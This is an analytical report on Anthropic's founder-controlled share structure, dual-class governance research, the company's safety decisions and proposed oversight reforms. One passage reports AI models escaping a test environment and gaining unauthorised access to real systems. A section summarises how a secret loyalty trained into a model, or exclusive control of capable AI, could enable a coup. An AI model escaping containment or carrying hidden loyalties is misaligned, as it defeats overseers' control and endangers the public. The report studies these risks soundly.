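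Pairing accounts for selection only on differences between companies that the researchers can observe. Sales grew by 41.9% a year at the dual-class companies in the first three years and by 39.9% at their partners, so the dual-class group was not obviously growing faster. But investors may have seen promise in it that the accounting figures didn't capture. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that high valuations may have allowed companies to insist on extra votes, and that the premium may have faded as investors' enthusiasm did.

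In a 2018 speech, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance as *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, compared dual-class companies with one another. He was speaking for himself, not the SEC. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2018), he argued that extra votes without an end date could leave investors with managers who had inherited control through family ties instead of earning it.

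The SEC's *Data Appendix to “The Case Against Corporate Royalty”* gives the figures behind the speech. Of 157 dual-class companies that listed between 2001 and 2016, 86 had perpetual extra votes and 71 had a sunset. After adjustments for industry, year, profitability and other differences, the two groups had similar q for the first two years. From the third year, the perpetual companies' q was about 0.66 lower, a gap equal to 37% of the typical value for a company with a sunset.

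This large gap comes from a small sample, with only 171 annual observations for the seventh year onwards, and the analysis is labelled preliminary in the appendix. Founders and early investors choose whether to include a sunset, and the adjustments cannot remove differences in character or bargaining power that affect both that choice and the company's later value. Anthropic's founder share would presumably count as having a sunset, because it ends when too few founders remain. The finding is therefore little help in judging whether a sunset of that kind, with no fixed date, is strict enough.

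### The returns on technology listings

Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 90 operating companies that listed in the United States in 2025. Of these, 37 (41%) had more than one class of shares. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Adams and Ferreira's figure of about 35% for the same year comes from a sample with different exclusions.

Ritter also calculated the three-year returns of investors who bought at the end of the first day of trading. The last column compares each group with established companies of similar size and valuation.

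| Listings from 1980 to 2024 | Number | Average return | Difference from comparable stocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Lichtenberg cited the technology figures in his report on Anthropic's share classes. They are the best available support for a technology founder who wants extra votes, but Ritter did not try to separate the effect of the votes from the quality of the companies. Outside technology, dual-class listings did badly, and only slightly better than single-class ones. If extra votes were generally good for shareholders, one would expect a clearer advantage there too.

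The average return can also be positive when most companies lost money. If nine out of ten companies lose 20% and the tenth gains 600%, the average return is 42%. Nearly half of the dual-class technology companies went public in 2015 or later, including 56 in 2021 alone, so the result depends heavily on one period.

Share returns also depend on what investors expected when they bought. If they already expect a founder to do well, they pay more at the start and later earn an ordinary return, so a high valuation need not lead to high returns. If they expect bad governance, they pay less and again earn an ordinary return. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter of 1990s listings, which found that dual-class companies sold at lower prices relative to earnings but had normal returns afterwards. The insiders who sold shares had paid for their control by accepting a lower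 price. Ritter's 19 points therefore suggest that investors either underestimated these technology companies or earned a higher return for taking more risk.

### Companies that changed their voting rules

Following the same company before and after it changes its voting structure is a better way to deal with selection. Kim and colleagues collected data on about 1,150 American companies that had dual-class shares at some time between 1971 and 2022. About 230 had adopted them after listing, and about 350 had switched to a single class.

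The study compared changes in q at companies that adopted extra votes with changes at companies that did not. In the year of adoption, q rose by an estimated 0.21 more at the companies that adopted them. Most of that gain lasted for five years, but it had almost disappeared after ten.

Kim and colleagues measured innovation by patents and how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose after companies adopted shares with extra votes and stayed higher, and it fell persistently after companies gave them up. An earlier version of the research, by Kim and Michaely, found that innovation at dual-class companies worsened with age compared with single-class ones. The newer study deserves more weight because it compares the same companies before and after they adopted or gave up extra votes. However, the companies' value did not stay high despite the additional patents, so shareholders may not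 have benefited.

This method controls for permanent differences between companies, but a founder can still choose when to change the voting rules. One who knows that a successful product is coming might secure extra votes just before announcing it. Kim and colleagues found no difference in trends before the change, which makes this less likely. They also argue that if selection alone explained the rise and fall in value, founders with extra votes should have put in less effort, but judging by the patents, they appear to have put in more. That argument depends on their model and on patents being a fair measure of a founder's effort. Many of the changes also date from the 1980s, when companies were trying to avoid hostile takeovers, so the findings may not apply well to young technology companies.

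The study also complicates Jackson's case for sunsets. At companies without a sunset, moving to equal votes lowered q at first, but at companies with one it had no clear effect. Kim and colleagues suggest that founders who expected to lose control had invested less in the company from the start. Jackson found that q rose when companies moved to equal votes, as did Cremers and colleagues, but their before-and-after figures had no comparison group. Investors also reacted more favourably, by about 5 percentage points, to the end of unequal votes at companies that had been listed for more than 12 years than at younger ones.

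Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, a rare case in which companies had no choice. According to Adams and Ferreira, Moortgat and colleagues (2025) found that share prices fell slightly at companies that had had dual-class shares since their founding and rose at those that had adopted them later. Adams and Ferreira question some of the statistics because the law affected every company at once. Even so, the result suggests that a single rule for all companies would help some shareholders and hurt others.

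### Whether founders stay too long

In Adams and Ferreira's data on US listings since 2000, chief executives of dual-class companies served an average of 6.2 of the first ten years after listing, compared with 6.5 at single-class companies. If extra votes mainly protected bad managers, the dual-class executives should have stayed longer. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) compared 79 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. Boards in both groups replaced chief executives about equally often, and poor performance was just as likely to be the reason. But buyers acquired only 16% of the dual-class companies, half the rate for the single-class ones.

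These figures weaken the claim that extra votes make a chief executive impossible to remove. They don't measure how long a founder keeps control, because a founder can leave the job and keep the votes, as Page and Brin did at Alphabet.

### Shareholder value and public harm

These studies all measure how founder control affects shareholders, and none measures harm to the public. A harmful product can raise q for years if the harm falls on people other than shareholders. Any profit that Meta made from the features in the states' child-safety case would have counted in its favour until investors began to expect the $18 billion settlement. An AI company that withheld a profitable but dangerous model would have a lower q, even if withholding it was the right decision.

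Share prices may not reliably reflect what investors expect to earn. Adams and Ferreira suggest that some shareholders value a founder's vision for its own sake. They cite a SpaceX investor who told Bloomberg, "I'm willing to overpay for it just to say I'm part of the thing." Investors who admire Anthropic's mission might also accept a high price, which would then reflect their approval as well as the profits they expect.

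None of the studies has a sample of AI companies controlled by a mission body, and there are too few such companies to form one. Many of the dual-class companies in the older research were family businesses or newspaper and broadcasting groups. Their controllers usually owned a large part of the equity, whereas Anthropic's trust owns none.

The research suggests that founder control becomes a problem for shareholders about seven years after a listing, which for Anthropic would be 2033. But its founders expect to make their most dangerous decisions well before then, during the years in which studies find investors in ordinary companies most content to leave founders in charge.

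## Whether freedom from investors has protected safety decisions

Anthropic has given up revenue for safety several times, but it has also loosened its main safety policy. It made all of these decisions before its listing. Anthropic planned to issue the founders' 50.1% share immediately before the offering closed, so these decisions are not evidence of that share's effects. They are still some evidence about freedom from investors, because outside investors already had little power over the company. In 2026, their preferred stock elected one of seven directors.

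| Decision | Date | Commercial cost | Who decided | Role of control rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holding back the first Claude | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | The founders, as managers | Neither the trust nor the founders' share existed |
| Dropping the promise to pause alone | February 2026 | None, since it removed a possible cost | The board, which has to consult the trustees | The trust's appointees were not yet a majority |
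| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | February 2026 | Federal sales, including a contract worth up to $200 million | Management, led by Dario Amodei | Investors had no vote on it |
| Limiting the release of Mythos | April 2026 | Lost or delayed general sales | Management, reportedly with the trustees' encouragement | The trustees advised but cast no vote |

### Holding back the first Claude

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, because it wanted more time for safety testing and did not want to start a race between AI companies. OpenAI started that race when it launched ChatGPT in November, and Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023. The delay may have cost Anthropic billions of dollars, though nobody can measure the loss because Claude might not have become as popular as ChatGPT did.

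The founders made this decision as managers of a small private company, a year before the trust existed. It is good evidence that they will sometimes accept a large loss for safety, but not that they need a special share to do so. The decision also shows how little one company's restraint can achieve, because it delayed the race by a few months at most.

### From a fixed promise to a conditional one

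Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of risk and the protections a model would need at each level. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that passed certain levels without the required protections, even if it had to pause while competitors carried on.

In October 2024, Anthropic revised the policy to be more flexible about which safeguards would be enough. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the protection it required against model theft by its own staff. However, it also applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them.

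The third version of the policy, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic now promises to consider a delay if it is ahead of its competitors and judges that going further would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI have equally capable models, and Anthropic's staff think the next one would be very dangerous. The old policy would have required a pause until the protections were ready, but the new promise would not apply because Anthropic would not be ahead. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, so Anthropic may rarely meet the condition of being ahead.

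In place of the old promise, Anthropic offered public risk reports every three to six months, outside review in some circumstances, and safety efforts at least equal to its competitors'. It argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, denied that this was a U-turn. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. In her view, the policy had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm chatbots already do.

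Nobody has reported that investors demanded the change. Under the policy, the board decides on revisions after consulting the trustees, who have not said publicly whether they agreed with this one. Anthropic's protection from investors did not keep the promise in place, and the company cited pressure from competitors.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In the same month, Anthropic refused to remove two limits from its contract with the US Department of Defense. According to *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026), the limits barred the military from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to power autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign firms such as Huawei.

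President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that the department had suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to drop the limits.

The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. The designation put much more revenue at risk, because it could drive away military contractors that used Claude in their own work. Anthropic told investors that holding its position had cost it revenue, but the public accounts do not give a total.

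On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported in November that the company was still in a legal battle with the White House.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon gives defenders of the structure more support than the other three decisions do. Amazon and Google both sell to the Pentagon and had reasons to prefer a settlement. At an ordinary company, shareholders of their size could have threatened to replace the directors. But an ordinary board could also have refused, since the business judgment rule would probably have protected it. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic's investors tried to force Amodei to give way. The refusal restricted only Claude, and the Pentagon could look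 for another company's model to do the same work.

### Limiting the release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The trustees reportedly encouraged this. If so, this is the best evidence so far that the trust influences safety decisions, though through advice. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board a week after the announcement.

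Amodei cited the Mythos delay when he replied to criticism from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Mowshowitz set out both men's evidence in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's included strict filtering of biology questions, support for export controls and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the weaker scaling policy.

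Amodei acknowledged that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each item on his list. For example, restricting the number of Mythos users is less of a sacrifice for a company short of computing capacity, and a reputation for having a model too powerful to sell is good publicity. Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions had been expensive and did not think any of them was a scheme, but he thought other legitimate considerations had compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

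### The case for locked control

According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Anthropic designed its structure so that it could develop AI without having to cut corners for profit. The lawyers who drafted the trust wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the founders thought laws and norms did not yet constrain AI companies the way they constrain makers of other powerful technologies. On this view, someone inside the company must be able to refuse a profitable risk, and investors must not be able to dismiss that person for it.

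Showing that the structure protects safety decisions would require an example of a decision that investors wanted to stop and could have stopped at an ordinary company. Anthropic's leaders have sometimes accepted losses, but no investor revolt is known to have failed because of the trust or the founders' votes. OpenAI has also delayed training and shelved a model, although its managers have no special votes.

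Anthropic also made its sacrifices while its sales were multiplying. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would last if the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic has not yet had to decide whether to pause a release while its sales were falling.

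People who are free to ignore investors can also damage the mission they are protecting. Fried and Reiter's summary of their paper, EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, gives the example of the ice cream maker, which Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let a self-appointing group of independent directors override it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The dispute cost Unilever billions in market value and led it in 2022 to give the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, even though the directors had been trying to end those sales.

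Fried and Reiter conclude that mission guardians can do too much as well as too little. A trust that forced Anthropic to stop might similarly strengthen a less careful competitor. But Ben & Jerry's is a single case about a political boycott, so it is weak evidence of how often such interventions would backfire at an AI company.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that safety could cost them money. NDTV Profit reported that the company said it might delay or abandon opportunities because of its public benefit purpose. Yeni Şafak reported that it also said safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without them. These warnings do not oblige Anthropic to delay anything.

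The company was much less willing to slow down on its own. In July 2026 Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for tools that could slow automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, all working at companies building advanced AI. Mowshowitz read the prospectus and found that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but wanted the rest of the industry to join in any further slowing. He also thought Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

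Anthropic's plan to build AI that improves its own successors depends on moving quickly. Mowshowitz interprets the company as expecting to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported that Anthropic described the plan to investors as a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps build the next. In September, Claude reportedly made more than 90% of the company's code contributions.

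In the same document, Anthropic warned investors about this plan. It said that a flaw in one model could pass undetected into later ones, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, said the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

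### Coxon and the open letter

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). That summer, each company had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both had paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

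According to Fortune (2026), Coxon said Anthropic's staff understood the dangers well but felt they had to be first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He did not blame shareholders. If he is right, freedom from investors does not slow the race, because the founders race out of conviction. Fortune (2026) also reported that two Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Their support is more persuasive than another resignation would have been, because they still worked at Anthropic and had something to lose.

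Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had loosened seven months earlier.

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published an open letter called the "MisAnthropic Statement". Its signatories, at least 80 by The National's count, said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and was trying to amass power in the name of the greater good. One was Oliver Hart, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts, including who should control what a contract leaves open.

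The signatories also accused Anthropic of lobbying for rules that suited it. The Center for AI Safety said the company had resisted safety bills in California and New York. Exame described a more mixed record. In 2024 Anthropic proposed changes to California's SB 1047, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, without formally supporting it. In 2025 it backed SB 53, a California law on transparency about safety practices. The center replied that Anthropic supports rules it already meets and resists those that would restrict its plans.

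The letter is weaker evidence than Coxon's account. Most signatories had never worked at Anthropic, and one, Igor Babuschkin, had co-founded its competitor xAI. Some wanted AI development to slow down and others wanted it to speed up, so they agreed on very little besides Anthropic's inconsistency. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the wording was too strong. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that some organisations agreed in private but feared that signing would harm their funding or relationships.

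Critics who say founder control frees Anthropic to race still need to show that investors would slow it down. Investors placed orders for nearly seven times the shares available, and outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet voted down every AI proposal in 2026. Investors might still slow the company for financial reasons. By November some were questioning whether the industry's huge investments would pay off soon, according to Hindustan Times. Shareholders with real votes might have demanded less spending on computing, which could have slowed development even if none of them cared about safety.

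### Why competition still presses on the founders

In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (2026), Frazier and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights, discussed Anthropic's prospectus and what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts starkly with profit. Tallarita's earlier work gives reasons to doubt that one would. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita examined more than 100 buyouts in states whose laws let directors consider employees and other groups. The directors negotiated gains for shareholders and often for executives, but very little for anyone else.

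Legal permission to look after the public, which Anthropic's directors also have, is therefore not enough. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Tallarita argued that even inventive structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive, and that governance should try to make safety profitable. Anthropic's founders may care more about the public than the directors in those buyouts did, but they need money to pursue their mission, and most of it has to come from customers or investors.

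Customers can leave much faster than shareholders can change a board. Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. At the third quarter's rate, that share is worth more than $13 billion a quarter. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, it would have to earn that money from older models while its competitors sold newer ones. Freely downloadable models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic also cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a much larger cut.

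Lost sales would soon affect safety too. Anthropic would have less money for research and its computing commitments, and staff paid in shares might move to a competitor, so even a founder who cares only about the mission would worry about sales. Competition could also weaken safeguards directly. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Boston 25 News that AI companies had trained their models to refuse dangerous questions. She wondered whether the companies would reconsider as open Chinese models that answer almost anything became stronger rivals.

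Anthropic's answer is that a careful company does more good in the race than outside it. Suppose its next model has a 4% chance of causing a disaster and a rival's has a 6% chance, and the two risks are independent. If both companies go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (0.96 × 0.94) ≈ 9.8%

If Anthropic stops and the rival carries on as before, the chance is 6%. Even if Anthropic is more careful than its rival, its participation therefore reduces the risk only if the rival would be more dangerous without it. In this example, stopping would do more harm than good only if the rival's risk then rose above 9.8%.

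Amodei believes Anthropic improves its rivals by leading a "race to the top" on standards. Coxon's account suggests that Anthropic also makes them hurry. Both effects are plausible, and neither the prospectus nor the open letter shows which is larger. *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an NDTV column, objected that the company can always use a rival to justify its own speed. Former employees told the columnist that it was difficult to contradict the company's view on existential risk, so few people inside may speak up if the argument for racing stops being true.

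### A few people with very capable AI

Another objection to founder control is that founders may have too much power, even if they are right about safety. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody has been able to seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group or even one person might no longer need anyone's cooperation.

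They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that governments and armies later use. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks that nobody else could match.

There is no sign that Anthropic's founders intend anything of the kind, but their positions could allow it. They run the company's computing, its scientific work and its interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model and might reveal a hidden loyalty. A conspiracy would still need other people at first, and seven founders would find it harder to keep a secret than one would. That protection weakens as Claude does more of the employees' work.

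The 50.1% share adds less to this danger than it may seem. The founders can use Anthropic's unreleased models because of their jobs, and the chief executive of a company with equal votes would have the same access. Control rights matter because they make founders who misuse that access harder to remove.

Some safety measures also concentrate power. The limited release of Mythos kept a powerful tool from criminals, but it let Anthropic decide which organisations could first use it to defend themselves. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter in favour of open models, objected that both Anthropic and the US government had shown they could restrict what everyone else does with frontier AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's concern about exclusive access lends that objection some support, though releasing such a model to everyone would also have helped attackers.

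Transferring control to dispersed investors would not solve the problem. They could do little to check a model for secret loyalties, and they might sell the company to whoever offered the most, as Twitter's shareholders sold to Elon Musk.

Government control has its own danger, since Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count heads of state and military officials among the people who might seize power. In the Pentagon dispute, officials wanted Anthropic to drop limits that included one on mass domestic surveillance. AI could read every file that such surveillance produces. The East German secret police kept files on a third of the population but never had enough officers to read them, according to Alex Randall, a former adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence quoted by Freedom Bunker. Platformer treated Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei as a case of government coercion.

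Gantt accepts that such uses are dangerous but objects to leaving the limits to Anthropic. Voters did not choose its founders, and a contract term lasts only as long as the company insists on it. He would rather have legislators set the limits in public law. Until they do, it helps that the company and the government are separate. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because the government did not own it, and a court that neither controlled could rule on the retaliation.

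## Changes that would make controllers more answerable

Investors have led most campaigns against founder control, and they mainly want the power to replace people who lose them money. The public needs someone who can stop a dangerous decision even when it is profitable. Giving investors more power can therefore leave the public less safe, because investors have a financial reason to replace a cautious director. The main possible changes at Anthropic would benefit different groups:

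| Change | Where the rule would go | Who would gain most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time limit on the founders' votes | Charter, exchange rules or federal law | Investors |
| Separate shareholder vote on founders' deals | Charter | Investors |
| Published agreements and reasons | Trust agreement | Investors and the public |
| Deadlines for filling board seats | Charter and trust agreement | The trust |
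| Outside bodies choosing some trustees | Trust agreement | The public |
| Wider right to enforce the public benefit | State law or trust agreement | The public |
| Outside safety evaluators | Contract or federal law | The public |

### A seven-year limit on special votes

In 2018, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII) petitioned the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to make newly listing companies move to one share, one vote within seven years. CII's own policy was stricter, at three to five years (IR Impact, *CII petitions exchanges for dual-class sunsets*, 2018). CII later drafted a federal law requiring such time limits, known as sunsets (Maine, *CII urges senators to sunset dual-class stock provisions, require diversity disclosure*, 2021). Investor groups in Asia and Australia have run similar campaigns (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Voting on Voting Rights*,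 2025).

A time limit deals with founders who stay in control too long and forces shareholders to reconsider an arrangement that suited the company's first leaders. Jesse Fried told Fortune that a governance structure has to work for decades, so its designers should imagine "successors who are not as congenial". A seven-year limit would also roughly match the point at which Cremers and colleagues found that the early premium on dual-class companies had become a discount.

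Taken literally, though, a one-share, one-vote rule would remove much more than the founders' control of Anthropic. The trust would lose its right to elect four directors. The Class N shares would gain votes, and Amazon and Google, which also compete with Anthropic, would each have more votes than all seven founders together. Seven years after OpenAI listed its shares, the same rule could end the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors.

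A narrower rule could apply only to the founders' Class F share. Anthropic's charter could end that share in November 2033 unless holders of most of the Class A shares not held by the founders voted to renew it. Bebchuk and Kastiel have proposed such renewal votes. If the share ended, the trust would keep its four seats and the founders could no longer overrule it, because the employees' Class E votes end when Class F does.

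The harm to the mission would probably come before the deadline, because founders who needed investors' support in 2033 would have a reason to please them in 2031 and 2032, perhaps by releasing models sooner. The limit would also do nothing about the decisions made before 2033, which the founders expect to be the most dangerous.

The limit would be hard to impose on Anthropic now, because the founders can defeat a charter change in the general vote and CII's 2018 proposal covered only companies seeking to list. Voting advisers can add some pressure. The adviser ISS generally recommends voting against directors at companies with unequal votes (Bell, Ben-Tzur and Gartland, 2026, *ISS Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Changes*). At Anthropic, such a recommendation could embarrass directors but not remove them.

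### A separate vote on conflicted deals

Other shareholders could vote separately on deals in which founders have a personal interest. Since SB 21, an independent committee's approval has been enough for most such deals. Anthropic's charter could require both the committee's approval and a majority of the votes cast by outside shareholders for any deal with a founder above $50 million, the threshold in Palantir's settlement.

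The charter could require the same vote before founders increased their control, as Cloudflare's founders tried to do after the company listed. Legal 500 reported that a lawsuit in the autumn of 2026 also challenged changes to Meta's share structure that would preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control. A separate vote would not prevent every such lawsuit, but it would show whether other shareholders had agreed.

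Letting shareholders vote on founders' conflicts of interest would do little harm to the mission if only founders' private gains counted as conflicts. If putting the mission ahead of profit also counted, shareholders could block the decisions that the structure is supposed to protect.

### Opening up the trust

Shareholders and the public cannot judge the trust properly without knowing who can override it. Anthropic and the trustees could publish the Trust Agreement and the Voting Agreement, as loops asked, and they would not need a new law to do so.

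The Trust Agreement could also require the trustees to give reasons. For example, they might have to explain, within 30 days of choosing a director, what expertise the board had lacked. They might also have to say whether they supported a change to Anthropic's safety policy. If this rule had existed in February 2026, outsiders would know what the trustees thought of dropping the promise to pause.

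Publishing reasons could make trustees more guarded in their discussions, and a detailed explanation might reveal a weakness that attackers could use. The trustees could publish sensitive parts later or give them only to a regulator. These drawbacks seem small compared with the benefit of knowing whether the trustees ever disagree with the company.

Publication would not fill an empty board seat like the one Jay Kreps left, which loops urged the trustees to fill. A 60-day limit would help only if missing it had a consequence. The charter could then let the trust's remaining directors appoint a temporary replacement to serve until the trustees elect a permanent one. For the seat that needs the nominating committee's consent, the charter could treat 14 days of silence as consent. A temporary appointment would reduce the main risk, which is a hurried choice.

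Even with a deadline, trustees would still choose their own successors. The New York Times trust shares that power with the family. Anthropic's trust could reserve two of its five places for people nominated by outside scientific or consumer organisations, which would make it harder for the trustees to exclude everyone who might challenge them or the company.

But outside bodies have their own loyalties. A scientific academy that depends on government money might hesitate to nominate someone who would resist the Pentagon, and an advocacy group might choose someone committed to a single cause. The Ben & Jerry's case shows how badly guardians can misjudge the effect of an intervention. Limiting outside bodies to two of the five places would give them a say in the trust but not control of it.

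### Enforcing the public benefit

If Anthropic's directors neglect the public, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue them for failing to balance the required interests. Delaware could let its attorney general sue as well. Legislators could also give the right to affected members of the public, but a competitor might then sue for its own advantage, as OpenAI accused Musk of doing. Some plaintiffs might argue that delaying a useful medical model had harmed humanity.

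An attorney general would have fewer private motives but might face political pressure. The Pentagon dispute shows how a government can punish a company for keeping a safety limit. Narrowing the attorney general's power would reduce that risk. For example, the office could sue only when directors had failed to consider a serious risk, and could not ask a judge to order a release.

OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general are the closest existing model. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's board could give its safety committee the same power now. Finding an outside enforcer would be harder because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has no parent charity for attorneys general to supervise.

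The trust agreement could name an independent protector, as Patagonia's does, with power to sue trustees who ignore the trust's purpose. This would not require legislation, though the protector would need money for lawyers. Denmark goes further by having a public authority supervise foundations.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed making the public a shareholder in big AI companies by giving half their share capital to a national fund, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). At Anthropic the fund could not outvote the founders even if it held every Class A share. The government would also gain a financial interest in fast releases. If a safety delay cut Anthropic's value by $40 billion, a fund with half the stock would lose $20 billion.

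### Evaluators inside the company

Directors, trustees and attorneys general need to learn about a danger before it causes harm. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, access to its offices and internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, except for limited redactions of matters such as customer data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

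A month earlier, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued that METR had too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR has acknowledged the social ties. The right to publish answers part of this criticism, since METR can warn the public if it disagrees with Anthropic. But six people have to follow the work of about 5,300, and they cannot stop a release.

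METR has shown some independence. Mowshowitz noted that it questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low. A finding that the risk is high will be a harder test of that independence.

Anthropic proposed firmer rules in June, which its *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarised. Every developer of the most advanced models would have to use at least one qualified evaluator. The Decoder reported that the plan included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that companies could not choose the most lenient one. The plan would also let the government block risky models.

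Congress was considering two other approaches. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would make the largest developers hire evaluators licensed by the Department of Commerce. It would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, warned that a shortage of licensed evaluators could become a bottleneck for developers, though the bill would require an annual check for this problem. Representative Josh Gottheimer wanted government staff to review models instead.

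On 30 November Dario Amodei published five principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they would require:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successors
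- safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further

InfoCom reported that Anthropic plans to try a much shorter wait of 14 days on its own. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. These steps suggest that Amodei is willing to accept some delay without a law, but the gap between 14 days and 60 supports his view that competition limits what one company will do alone.

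Critics attacked the November plan from opposite sides. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argued that the plan would give power to evaluators from the same social movement as Anthropic's founders. The blog goes too far in claiming that Anthropic and its allies control these evaluators, but its concern is a good reason not to let companies choose their own. Representative Greg Casar thought slowing down was too weak and called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

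The details of a law could weaken it considerably. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic leaked, and Nathan Calvin objected that it required the government to meet a very high standard to block a model. Mowshowitz was not convinced that the draft was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. In November, Amodei instead asked for federal minimums that states could exceed, and wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they followed the new rules.

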